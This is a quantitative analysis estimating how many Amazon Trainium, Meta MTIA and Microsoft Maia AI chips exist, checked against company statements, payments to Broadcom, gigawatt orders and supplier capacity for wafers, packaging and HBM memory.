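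There is less evidence for Anthropic's share. Amazon said that revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew by 150% in the third quarter of 2025, as Rainier was coming online. That made it 2.5 times the previous quarter's revenue, so 60% of it was new. If all the new revenue came from Rainier and every chip rented for the same price, Rainier had at least 60% of the rented chips. This share excludes the chips Amazon uses for its own services. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is the only large outside user and needs much more Trainium2 capacity than Amazon does for services such as Alexa and Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

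With the central values, the formula gives:

(714,000 + 320,000) ÷ 0.775 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.78 million

Epoch AI's simulation gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. The simulated figure is probably higher because a low value for Anthropic's share raises the total more than a high value reduces it. A 60% share increases the total by 25%, while a 90% share reduces it by only 17%.

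| Changed input | All Trainium2 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.78 million | – |
| New Carlisle has 500,000 chips | 1.41 million | −21% |
| New Carlisle has 1 million chips | 2.27 million | +28% |
| Madison has 190,000 chips | 1.56 million | −13% |
| Madison has 540,000 chips | 2.16 million | +21% |
| Rainier has 85% of Anthropic's chips | 1.62 million | −9% |
| Anthropic has 90% of all Trainium2 | 1.48 million | −17% |
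| Both shares are at the top of their ranges | 1.35 million | −24% |
| Both shares are at the bottom of their ranges | 2.46 million | +38% |

The last result is very close to Epoch AI's first estimate of 2.5 million. Epoch AI may have started with low shares, although higher site counts would have had the same effect.

Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is inside the simulation's interval, but this is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because Epoch AI published this version of the model after Amazon had given its figure. Epoch AI's January estimate of 2.5 million is a fairer test, because Epoch AI published it without knowing Amazon's figure.

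### Why the first estimate was too high

If the site counts were right, the two campuses held 74% of Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Anthropic's older capacity, at 15% of its total, would add about 182,000 chips. That leaves only about 184,000 for Amazon and every other customer. According to Amazon, Trainium2 also runs most of the inference on Bedrock, which more than 100,000 companies use. The remaining chips might have been enough for this, but with little to spare.

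The delivery dates are harder to reconcile with the site counts. In Epoch AI's revised timeline, Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 450,000 in the first half of 2025, for a total of 750,000. Epoch AI's data-centre model also puts 750,000 at the two Rainier campuses by the middle of 2025. Both figures can be right only if Amazon had sent every Trainium2 it had received to those campuses, leaving none for the capacity Anthropic was already using elsewhere.

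The same problem appears at New Carlisle later in the year. To go from nearly 500,000 chips in October to 714,000 in late December, the campus needed at least 214,000 more. On the revised timeline, Amazon received about 3,500 Trainium2 chips a day in the second half of 2025. New Carlisle would therefore have needed between two-thirds and all of the chips delivered between the two dates, depending on when in October Amazon's count applied.

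The site counts were therefore probably too high, most likely because some buildings were finished and cooled before all their chips were installed. The February release gives a lower figure for Rainier, "500,000+" chips, but Amazon may have been repeating the milestone of nearly 500,000 it announced in October, or counting New Carlisle alone. If the figure is instead a current count of both campuses, Epoch AI overcounted their chips by up to a factor of two.

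The model's estimate probably differs from Amazon's figure because several moderate errors went in the same direction and the formula multiplies them. No single large error is needed to explain the gap. With 550,000 chips at New Carlisle, 320,000 at Madison, a Rainier share of 80% and an Anthropic share of 78%, the formula gives 1.39 million chips, and all four values are well within Epoch AI's ranges.

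Some public evidence already favoured a lower number in January. The Free Press Journal had reported Garman's statement in early December that AWS had deployed over a million Trainium chips. A company with more than 2 million would probably have said so. The investment bank Morgan Stanley had forecast in February 2025 that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Neither figure could prove the estimate wrong, because the forecast was almost a year old and Garman's "over a million" had no upper limit, but together they were a good reason to give the lower shares less weight.

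### How to read "1.4 million chips landed"

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors on a call that the company had landed "over 1.4 million" Trainium chips, according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. This is a lower bound, but the true figure is unlikely to be much higher, because a company that gives one decimal place and wants to impress investors would have said 1.5 million if it could.

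Even if "landed" excluded chips waiting for installation, those chips could not account for the estimate of 2.5 million. Even a true total of 1.9 million would mean that 500,000 chips, more than three months of deliveries, sat idle while customers had taken all the available capacity. A few weeks' worth of waiting chips is more believable.

The date makes little difference either, because at the pace of late 2025 Amazon would have received about 127,000 chips between New Year and 5 February, or 9% of the total.

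Garman's "over a million" from December is consistent with the February number, though he was counting all Trainium chips that AWS had "deployed" and the February statement covered only Trainium2. At 3,500 chips a day, a stock of 1.4 million on 5 February implies about 1.17 million on 2 December. Subtracting one million from 1.4 million would give 400,000 chips in 65 days, almost twice that rate, but only because the December number was so loosely rounded.

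Amazon's releases also use "subscribed", "committed" and "reserved" to mean that customers have agreed to take capacity, which doesn't show how many chips exist. Amazon said in February that it expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026, but didn't say how large that supply was. Jassy later wrote that customers had already reserved much of Trainium4, which Amazon said was still about 18 months from broad availability.

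### What the analysts' figures add

Morgan Stanley's forecast of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 turned out to be very accurate. SemiAnalysis estimated that Amazon's suppliers made about four times as many of the chips in 2025 as in 2024. Splitting Amazon's 1.4 million by that ratio gives 1.12 million for 2025. Some of this agreement may be luck, because Morgan Stanley was forecasting almost a year ahead from TSMC's allocation of CoWoS packaging, which comes before delivery.

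The research firm Omdia estimated that Amazon deployed 1.3 million Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024. Amazon's similar figure of 1.4 million doesn't corroborate this estimate, because it covers only Trainium2 and includes 2025. If about 300,000 of Omdia's chips were Trainium2, the other million were Trainium1 and Inferentia. SemiAnalysis's chart implies only about 200,000 of these older chips, because it puts their 2024 production at roughly 14% of all Trainium2 production in 2024 and 2025.

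A million older chips would fit Amazon's statements only if most of them were Inferentia or if Garman left Trainium1 out of his "over a million". Otherwise he could have claimed about 2 million Trainium chips in December 2025. Omdia may also have estimated far more Trainium2 chips for 2024 than Epoch AI does. The lower figure seems more likely to be right, but the evidence is too weak to rule out either.

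The two counts differ by a factor of five, but this has only a moderate effect on total computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium1 and Inferentia2 chips each have about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power on paper. At that rate, 200,000 chips equal about 39,000 H100s and would make up 4% of the combined computing power of these chips and the 1.4 million Trainium2s. A million chips equal about 197,000 H100s and would make up 18%. Epoch AI models only 2024 and 2025, so its figures leave out any Trainium1 and Inferentia chips that Amazon installed earlier.

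Morgan Stanley had expected TSMC to produce about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 229,000 H100s, or a quarter of the whole Trainium2 stock. Epoch AI left Trainium3 out of its model because it had little evidence, and accepted that its total might be too low.

Jassy's later remarks support leaving Trainium3 out of the count for the end of 2025. In February 2026, he said Amazon had "just started shipping" Trainium3, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS' $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*, and he later dated the start to the beginning of 2026. AWS data centres probably had some of the chips for the December launch, but far fewer than 180,000. If TSMC did produce that many in 2025, most of them belong in the 2026 count. Leaving Trainium3 out of an estimate for late 2026, however, would be a serious omission.

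### An accelerator every 14 seconds

In its April 2026 results, Amazon reported that it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips in the previous 12 months, over half of them Trainium. That makes at least 1.05 million Trainium chips across all generations.

The 2.1 million Trainium and Nvidia chips that Amazon reported receiving in 12 months provide a second check on the January estimate. On Epoch AI's revised timeline, Amazon received about 800,000 Trainium2 chips between May and December 2025. If it received Trainium chips at the same pace until the end of April, the 12-month total would be about 1.23 million, or 59% of the 2.1 million. If the total at the end of 2025 had been 2.5 million, with the same pattern of growth, Amazon would have received about 2.2 million Trainium chips in the 12 months, which is more than it reported for Trainium and Nvidia chips together.

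The July highlights from Amazon (2026) named Trainium customers but gave no number of chips. On the October call, Jassy gave an installation rate. According to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, he said AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, the rate that Garman repeated in December. That is about 6,170 a day, so a 92-day quarter would bring:

6,170 × 92 ≈ 568,000 accelerators

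Jassy said "about", so the true interval could be from 13.5 to 14.5 seconds, which gives 548,000 to 589,000 a quarter. The larger problem is that he, like Garman, did not separate Trainium from Nvidia GPUs.

The rate comes to about 2.25 million chips a year, only 7% more than Amazon reported in April. AWS may have been adding computing power mostly through stronger chips, or Jassy's figure may have been an average over the past year. It is also unclear how Amazon counts an Nvidia package with two dies. Jassy's remark alone doesn't show whether Trainium deliveries were rising, since a change in the mix of chips could hide a large increase or decrease.

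Goldstuck reported that AWS plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, which gives a rough idea of the mix. At a million a year, about 1.25 million of the annual 2.25 million chips would be other types, presumably nearly all Trainium. That would be 56% of the total, close to the share for the 12 months to April.

An estimator could use this to update the February Trainium count. At one accelerator every 14 seconds, AWS would have added 1.64 million in the 266 days between 5 February and Jassy's statement on 29 October. If 40% to 65% were Trainium, AWS added 660,000 to 1.07 million Trainium chips. Adding the 1.4 million to 1.5 million from February gives a stock of about 2.1 million to 2.6 million Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips, with a central estimate of 2.3 million. The figure deserves grade B in the inventory. It is much less certain than Amazon's own count because it assumes both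 the Trainium share and a constant rate over the whole period.

The range for computing power is wider. The 2.3 million chips would equal about 1.5 million H100s if all those added since February were Trainium2, or about 2.1 million if they were all Trainium3. The total is probably nearer the upper figure, since Trainium3 was new and in demand, but Amazon has not said when Trainium2 production ended.

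The installation rate will become harder to interpret. Amazon could count the decoding chip in its Trainium3SR system as an accelerator too, and a rate for AWS's own data centres would miss any Trainium chips Amazon sells to outside customers.

### Revenue from Trainium and Graviton together

In 2026, Amazon gave revenue figures for its chips more often than unit counts. The revenue figures are annual run rates, meaning recent sales scaled to a full year.

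| Date of results | Run rate | Chips that Amazon named |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2026 | Over $10 billion | Trainium and Graviton |
| 29 April 2026 | Over $20 billion | Trainium, Graviton and Nitro |
| 30 July 2026 | Over $25 billion | None, only "its chips business" |

Graviton is a general-purpose processor for ordinary cloud work, and Nitro handles networking and similar tasks inside AWS servers. Neither is an AI accelerator. The run rate doubled between February and April, but Amazon added Nitro to the total during that time, which may account for some of the increase.

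An estimator can learn little about Trainium from a combined total like February's. Jassy said that Graviton had a multibillion-dollar run rate and was growing by more than 50% a year, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. The combined business was growing by at least 100%. Suppose the growth rates were exactly 50% and 100%, and the combined run rate was exactly $10 billion. The combined run rate a year earlier would have been $5 billion. Even if all of that came from Graviton, Graviton's run rate in February 2026 would have been $7.5 billion at most. "Multibillion" suggests at least $2 billion, so Trainium's run rate would have been between $2.5 billion and $8 billion.

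Converting Trainium's revenue into a number of chips requires the average rent, and large customers such as Anthropic negotiate theirs in private. At a hypothetical 50 cents an hour, a chip rented all year earns $4,380, so the revenue would represent 571,000 to 1.83 million chips. At a dollar an hour, it would represent 285,000 to 913,000. The highest estimate is more than six times the lowest. Amazon itself gave the number of chips as 1.4 million in the same set of results.

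Changes in revenue are also poor evidence of changes in the number of chips, because rental prices change. Jassy said in October that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year, according to the translated transcript published by 鲍. AWS could therefore earn more from the same chips. He also reported that revenue commitments for Trainium had grown more than twentyfold in a year, but like Broadcom's orders, these can precede deliveries by years.

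In its July results, Amazon reported a run rate of more than $25 billion for its chips business and the same amount for AWS's AI business. Revenue from renting out Trainium is probably included in both figures, so adding them would count it twice.

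## Counting Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Amazon's count of its Trainium2 chips was precise enough to reveal a large error in an outside estimate. Meta has given only an order of magnitude for MTIA, and there is even less evidence for Microsoft's Maia. An inventory can list both families but can give a number only for MTIA.

*Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), an article by Meta engineers, reports that the company has "deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips in production". This most likely means chips running in March 2026, because the engineers also describe the tools they use to operate hundreds of thousands of chips. The quoted words alone could also mean all chips deployed since the first generation, including those Meta has since scrapped.

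### Why most of the chips were older

In a newsroom post the same month, Meta (2026) wrote that the deployed chips run inference for posts and ads. The MTIA 300 instead trains the models that rank posts and ads. It was the only one of the four new generations that Meta had put into production, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Meta had tested the MTIA 400 only in its labs and planned to mass-deploy the 450 and 500 in 2027. The inference chips must therefore have been almost entirely MTIA 100s and 200s.

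Epoch AI's description of these two models as a "small fraction of an H100" is imprecise, so the table assumes one-twentieth in the low case and one-fifth in the high case.

| Case | Chips | H100 equivalents per chip | Total H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200,000 | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 500,000 | 0.10 | 50,000 |
| High | 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 200,000 |

The high case has 20 times the computing power of the low case.

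A small share of newer chips would raise the total considerably. SiliconANGLE gives the MTIA 300 a peak of 1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.61 H100 equivalents. If 50,000 of the 500,000 chips in the middle case were MTIA 300s, the total would rise from 50,000 to about 75,000 H100 equivalents, and the MTIA 300s would provide 40% of it.

### What Meta paid Broadcom

Meta's payments to Broadcom became public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sat on Meta's board. US securities rules require a listed company to disclose transactions above $120,000 in which one of its directors has a material interest. Deka (2024) reported that Meta paid Broadcom about $500 million for components in 2023. Meta disclosed about $987 million for 2024, and its *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives about $2.3 billion for 2025.

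The next table shows how many chips the payments could have bought at $2,000 to $3,000 each if all the money had been spent on chips.

| Year | Paid to Broadcom | Chips at $3,000 | Chips at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $500 million | 167,000 | 250,000 |
| 2024 | $987 million | 329,000 | 494,000 |
| 2025 | $2.3 billion | 767,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Total | $3.8 billion | 1.26 million | 1.89 million |

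The real numbers should be well below these, because the payments also cover design, engineering and other Broadcom components, which probably include networking chips.

The price range is an assumption, since neither Meta nor Broadcom publishes a price for MTIA. The closest sourced estimate is Epoch AI's for the TPU v5e, another small inference chip from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates a price of $2,000 to $3,500, with a median of $2,700. At the median, $987 million would buy 366,000 chips.

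The older MTIA chips may have cost less than $2,000 each. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta is moving to CoWoS packaging with the 300 series, which suggests that the MTIA 100 and 200 don't use HBM. At $1,000 a chip, the 2024 payment would buy 987,000 chips, twice the table's highest figure for that year. The table therefore gives upper limits only if $2,000 is the lowest plausible price.

The same range is far too low for the MTIA 300. The chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM, which would cost $3,240 at $15 per gigabyte. At the 53% margin estimated earlier for Broadcom's custom chips, the memory alone would add about $6,900 to the price. Meta's entire 2025 payment would then buy at most about 330,000 MTIA 300s.

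The payments don't narrow Meta's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips by much. At $2,700 each, 200,000 chips would cost $540 million, or 14% of what Meta paid over the three years. A million would cost $2.7 billion, leaving only $1.1 billion for engineering, other components and any MTIA 300s. A million is possible, but the lower half of the range looks more likely.

The 2025 figure also affects the TPU count. Epoch AI attributed about $12 billion of Broadcom's roughly $13 billion in XPU revenue for fiscal 2025 to Google, which leaves $1 billion for everyone else. If all of Meta's $2.3 billion was for XPUs, Google could have spent at most $10.7 billion, and the TPU count for the year would fall by 11%. If half of it was for XPUs, the count would fall by about 1%. Broadcom's fiscal year ended two months before Meta's, so the comparison is approximate.

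This source of evidence is about to disappear. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) reported in April that Tan would leave Meta's board when his term expired at the annual meeting, which took place on 27 May (Meta, 2026). He now advises Meta on its chip strategy, but the disclosure covers only directors, executives, large shareholders and their families. Meta may still publish a figure for 2026 in its next proxy statement, because Tan was a director for almost five months of the year. After that, Tan's role would no longer require Meta to report its payments to Broadcom.

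### What a gigawatt order reveals

In April 2026, Meta announced a commitment to Broadcom that "exceeds 1GW", the first phase of a rollout of several gigawatts (Meta, 2026). Gigawatts in such an order refer to the total electrical power needed to run the hardware (SiliconANGLE, *Meta doubles down on partnership with Broadcom on custom AI processors*, 2026).

Dividing a gigawatt by the power of one chip module gives an upper limit on the number of chips. Wccftech's *Meta ‘Sprays Out’ Four MTIA AI Chips in Two Years* lists the power of each generation. In the last two columns of the table, the modules are assumed to get two-thirds of the total power, which leaves the rest for everything else in the data centre.

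| Chip | Module power | H100 equivalents per chip | Upper limit per gigawatt | Chips at two-thirds of the power | Their H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | 800 W | 0.61 | 1,250,000 | 833,000 | 0.5 million |
| MTIA 400 | 1,200 W | 3.0 | 833,000 | 556,000 | 1.7 million |
| MTIA 450 | 1,400 W | about 3.5 | 714,000 | 476,000 | 1.7 million |
| MTIA 500 | 1,700 W | 5.1 | 588,000 | 392,000 | 2.0 million |

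The 8-bit peaks of the MTIA 400 and 500 come from Tom's Hardware, and the 450's is inferred from Meta's percentages. The 500 performs 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, 43% more than the 450, so the 450 performs about 21,000 trillion. Meta says this is six times the 450's 16-bit speed, so its 16-bit peak is about 3,500 trillion, and its 8-bit peak is probably twice that.

The same percentages cast doubt on the Tom's Hardware figure of 18,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the MTIA 400. The 450 has 75% more 4-bit throughput than the 400, which implies 12,000 trillion for the 400. The discrepancy would not affect a count that uses 8-bit peaks.

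Meta's order may not be for any of these four chips. The Next Web's *Meta and Broadcom extend their AI chip deal to 2029* (2026) reports that the new chips will use a 2-nanometre process, whereas the 300 series and its successors reportedly use 3 nanometres. If the order were for a later chip that drew 2,500 watts, the upper limit would fall to 400,000 chips.

The commitment also doesn't show how many chips have already been delivered. In September, Tan expected deliveries for the gigawatt to start in the second half of 2027. Anyone who counted the gigawatt as existing capacity in April 2026 would have added up to 2 million H100 equivalents, ten times the high case for Meta's whole MTIA fleet.

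Prices confirm that an order of this size is far beyond what Meta had been buying. Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026) reports that Meta is to pay AMD "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt for 6 gigawatts of equipment. That price includes complete computers, but Tan's figures start at about $10 billion per gigawatt for Broadcom's part alone. Ten billion dollars is more than four times what Meta paid Broadcom in 2025.

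An estimator also cannot work out the number of MTIA chips from the power supply of Meta's data centres, because Meta has agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips as well.

### Microsoft's Maia

Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft's first Maia chip, the Maia 100, was designed more for image processing than for generative AI. Maia 200 arrived about six months late, after OpenAI asked for design changes and members of the chip team left. Microsoft deployed it in January 2026 at its data centre in Des Moines, Iowa.

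Each Maia 200 performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, equal to 2.5 H100s, and uses 750 watts. Microsoft claims 30% better performance per dollar than the best hardware already in its fleet. That might be a reason to buy many, but it doesn't show how many Microsoft has bought.

None of the methods used for the other families fills this gap. Satellite images could show the cooling capacity at Des Moines, but not how much of it serves Maia, because Microsoft also runs Nvidia and AMD chips. If Maia 200 modules used two-thirds of a building's power, each megawatt would support about 890 of them, but this rate can't give a chip count without the number of megawatts set aside for Maia.

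Revenue doesn't help either. Marvell, which has worked on Maia, projects up to $11 billion in revenue from custom AI chips in 2026. If all of it came from Maia at a hypothetical price of $10,000 per chip, that would mean 1.1 million chips. But the total also includes Trainium, so this upper limit is too high to be useful.

The evidence here doesn't support any count of Maia chips. The inventory should leave the number blank, because a zero would imply that Microsoft has none. It should list the MTIA order separately from the fleet so that nobody adds the two together.

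| Field | MTIA order | Maia |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Not stated | Maia 200 |
| Unit | Gigawatt | Package |
| Stage | Ordered | Running |
| Date | April 2026 | January 2026 |
| Range | More than 1 | Unknown |
| Source grade | D | None |

### When a small family can be left out

Epoch AI tracks chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon, but not MTIA or Maia. Leaving out MTIA was reasonable for a world total in early 2026, because even the high case of 200,000 H100 equivalents is 1.3% of Epoch AI's total of 15 million. The uncertainty in the TPU count alone is much larger.

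The case for omitting Maia is weaker, because nobody outside Microsoft can show that the number of chips is small. About 59,000 Maia 200s would equal 1% of the 15 million. At two-thirds of the power, they would need 67 megawatts, or 3% of the 2.2 gigawatts that Tom's Hardware reports for Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana. Microsoft could fit them into a small part of one large campus.

MTIA's share could also grow quickly. Tan expected production shipments to Meta, probably of the MTIA 400, in the quarter ending 1 November 2026. Every 50,000 of those chips would add about 150,000 H100 equivalents, three times the middle case for the entire fleet in March. The March figure could therefore be far too low as an estimate for the end of 2026.

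MTIA may remain a small part of the worldwide total. If there were 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and the number doubled every seven months, there would be about 160 million by the end of 2027. A full gigawatt of MTIA 500s would be little more than 1% of that, and Meta would have received only part of its order by then.

MTIA matters more in an estimate of Meta's computing power than in a global one. Meta (2026) expects capital expenditure of $125 billion to $145 billion this year. If its payments to Broadcom doubled again to $4.6 billion, they would be less than 4% of that. The $10 billion for a gigawatt would be 7% to 8% of a budget that size, which is too much to leave out of an estimate for one company.

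H100 equivalents based on peak speed also understate what these chips can do in inference. The MTIA 300 has about a quarter of Ironwood's peak 8-bit speed but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Including these chips therefore matters more when estimating how many users Meta could serve than when estimating how large a model it could train.

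## Checking the counts against wafers, packaging and memory

Nobody outside Microsoft can show that the Maia fleet is small by looking at Maia alone. But Maia needs silicon wafers, packaging and memory from the same few suppliers as other large AI chips, and outsiders can estimate how much of each those suppliers made. If the chips already counted used nearly all of that supply, few others can exist. The comparison is also a check on the TPU and Trainium counts, because a count that needs more packaging than TSMC could supply must be too high.

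Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists cross-checking Epoch's sales estimates as one purpose of such a comparison. The documentation covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in 2024 and 2025.

### From chips to components

Three formulas convert a number of chips into the components needed to make them:

Logic wafers = chips × dies per chip ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

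CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Dies per wafer is the number of processor dies that fit on a 300-millimetre wafer, and die yield is the share of those dies that work. TSMC mounts each package's dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon that it also makes on a wafer. Packages per wafer is the number of interposers that fit on one wafer. Packaging yield, the share of finished packages that work, appears in all three formulas because failed packages use up components too.

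The 310,000 Ironwoods (TPU v7) that Epoch AI estimated from Broadcom's revenue forecast for January to March 2026 make a good example. Their dimensions come from analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley. Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain*, give Ironwood two dies of 700 square millimetres each and 16 packages per CoWoS wafer. About 72 dies of that size fit on a wafer if the outer 3 millimetres stay empty. Epoch AI puts die yields at 50–85% for advanced chips. With a die yield of 60%, a packaging yield of 97% and memory at $15 per gigabyte, the results are:

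Logic wafers = 310,000 × 2 ÷ (72 × 0.60 × 0.97) ≈ 14,800

CoWoS wafers = 310,000 ÷ (16 × 0.97) ≈ 20,000

HBM spending = 310,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.97 ≈ $920 million

The logic result is the least certain of the three physical estimates, because die yields are secret. The same chips need 17,800 wafers at 50% yield and 10,400 at 85%. Chan and colleagues assume 152,000 wafers for 2.32 million Ironwoods. That ratio gives 20,300 wafers for this quarter and a die yield of only 42%. For Trainium3, which they also describe as having two 700-square-millimetre dies on a 3-nanometre process, their figures imply a yield of 52%.

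The number of packages per wafer is easier to check because outsiders can see the layout. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* describes two compute chiplets, eight memory stacks and a few small input-output chiplets. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimetres for each memory stack, so the compute dies and memory alone cover about 2,370 square millimetres. By a rough geometric approximation, 15 interposers of that size fit on a wafer, so 16 is probably near the upper limit. At 14 packages per wafer, the requirement would rise to 22,800 CoWoS wafers. Even at 16, packaging one Ironwood costs about $770, compared with $495 at the 25 per wafer in the earlier illustration.

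### Dating the components

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafers ten weeks before shipment and that the packages and their memory enter the CoWoS line eight weeks before shipment.

A quarter has 13 weeks, so if chips ship at an even pace, a ten-week lag puts 10/13 of the logic wafers in the previous quarter and 3/13 in the same quarter. An eight-week lag would put 8/13, or 62%, of the packaging and memory in the previous quarter, which Epoch AI rounds up to two-thirds.

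| Component | Total for 310,000 Ironwoods | October to December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 14,800 | 11,400 | 3,400 |
| CoWoS wafers | 20,000 | 13,300 | 6,700 |
| HBM | $920 million | $610 million | $310 million |

Most of the material for chips sold in early 2026 therefore belongs in the 2025 accounts. Epoch AI's FAQ gives the logic lag as 12 weeks instead of 10. Using 12 weeks would move another 2,300 wafers into 2025, a fifth more than in the table, without changing the total.

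### Estimating the supply

TSMC publishes its wafer revenue for each generation of manufacturing process. In the last quarter of 2025, 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion. Epoch AI divides this by a price of $20,000 per wafer to get 400,000 wafers, then by TSMC's estimated 90% share of the world's advanced capacity to get about 445,000 worldwide. The same calculation gives 640,000 wafers for the 5-nanometre family and about 3.8 million for both families over the whole year.

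The price is an average over many customers. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC produced 1.185 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, and Epoch AI's method gives 1.278 million, or 8% more. Chan and colleagues use $26,000 per wafer for 2026. At that price, the fourth-quarter revenue would correspond to only 308,000 wafers, but the $26,000 figure may reflect price rises after that quarter.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI takes industry reports for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints are 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025:

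(37,500 + 70,000) ÷ 2 × 12 = 645,000 wafers in 2025

The total is 600,000 using the low ends of the reported ranges and 690,000 using the high ends. These figures measure TSMC's packaging capacity, and the company may have packaged less.

The memory maker Micron put the whole HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. To split these annual totals by quarter, Epoch AI divides one maker's quarterly HBM revenue by that maker's estimated market share. The quarterly figures are much less reliable than the annual totals because they depend on that estimated share. For example, Micron reported nearly $2 billion in HBM revenue in one quarter of 2025, which would make the whole market about $9.5 billion if its share was 21%, or $11.1 billion if its share was 18%.

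Counting gigabytes would avoid the need for a price, but gigabytes can be confused with gigabits. Chan and colleagues estimate 2026 demand at about 32 billion gigabits, or 4 billion gigabytes. A heading in *Taiwan Computex preview*, a later note by the same team (Chan, Yen and colleagues), gives 33 billion gigabytes, about eight times too much.

The Ironwood components in the table equal 2.6% of the 3-nanometre wafers, 6.7% of the CoWoS capacity and 5.5% of the HBM available in the last quarter of 2025. Memory would have been the first limit on making more Ironwoods. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 97% of HBM that quarter but 84% of CoWoS capacity. That left enough memory for roughly 110,000 more Ironwoods and enough packaging for about 490,000.

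### The room left for uncounted chips

| Component | Supply in 2025 | Nvidia's share, 2024 | Nvidia's share, 2025 | Four designers' share, 2025 | Left over in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.8 million wafers | 5.4% | 7.4% | about 10% | 3.4 million wafers |
| CoWoS | 645,000 wafers | 53.4% | 58.5% | about 87% | 84,000 wafers |
| HBM | $35 billion | 45.6% | 69.3% | about 90% | $3.5 billion |

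In 2024, the four designers used only 7.1% of advanced logic but about 66% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). For 2025, Epoch AI attributes about 13% of CoWoS packaging and 8% of HBM to Google, and 6% of HBM to Amazon.

The leftover logic wafers could hold dies for more than 70 million Ironwoods. Most of them went into phones and computers, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four AI designers together. A secret programme of a million chips would be invisible in these figures. It would be much harder to hide in the other two:

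84,000 CoWoS wafers × 16 × 0.97 ≈ 1.3 million Ironwoods

$3.5 billion × 0.97 ÷ (192 × $15) ≈ 1.2 million Ironwoods

A chip like Ironwood needs both memory and advanced packaging, so the smaller result is the limit, and it is still large at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents. But other companies used part of the leftover packaging. Chan and colleagues assign 46,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025 to Marvell, Xilinx (which belongs to AMD but doesn't make its AI accelerators), the design house GUC and a group of smaller customers. Subtracting those leaves 38,000 wafers, enough for about 590,000 Ironwoods. Neither limit is likely to apply to Meta's older MTIA chips, because they don't seem to use HBM or CoWoS.

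The remainder is a small difference between two large estimates, so its percentage error is much larger than either of theirs. If CoWoS supply was 600,000 wafers, 39,000 remain, and if it was 690,000, 129,000 remain. A 7% error in supply therefore changes the remainder by more than half. If the estimate of the four designers' use is also off by 5% in either direction, the remainder could be from 11,000 to 157,000 wafers.

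The HBM result depends on the assumed memory price. Supply is taken from the makers' revenue, but the four designers' use is calculated by multiplying gigabytes by that price. If the designers paid 10% less than Epoch AI assumes, their share falls from 90% to 81%, and the share left for other buyers rises from 10% to 19%.

Epoch AI's simulation suggests that some supply was left over in 2025 as a whole. The probability that the four designers' estimated use exceeded supply that year was about zero for CoWoS and 5% for HBM. Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. In the first quarter of 2025, the four used an estimated 99% of CoWoS, which leaves about 1,200 wafers, much too small a margin to tell whether use exceeded supply.

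The remainder for the last quarter of 2024 reflects stockpiling by Chinese companies before American export controls took effect. Buyers outside the four took $2.65 billion of HBM that quarter, more than a third of supply. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in December alone, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion if most were 16-gigabyte stacks.

Logic wafer supply may become a stricter check on the counts. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, all the main accelerator families are moving to 3 nanometres in 2026, and AI will account for most of the demand for that process. Chan and colleagues' estimate is lower, with accelerators using about 545,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, or 31% of supply at the late-2025 rate. The true share is probably higher because their list gives no wafer figures for Nvidia's Vera processors,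 but several hundred thousand wafers would still remain for other products.

### A test on the Trainium error

Epoch AI's first Trainium2 count is a good test of what the component check can detect, because Amazon's statement later showed that the count was far too high. In January 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 2.0 million Trainium2 chips for 2025. The later component model has 1.09 million, so the first count included about 910,000 chips that Amazon never received that year.

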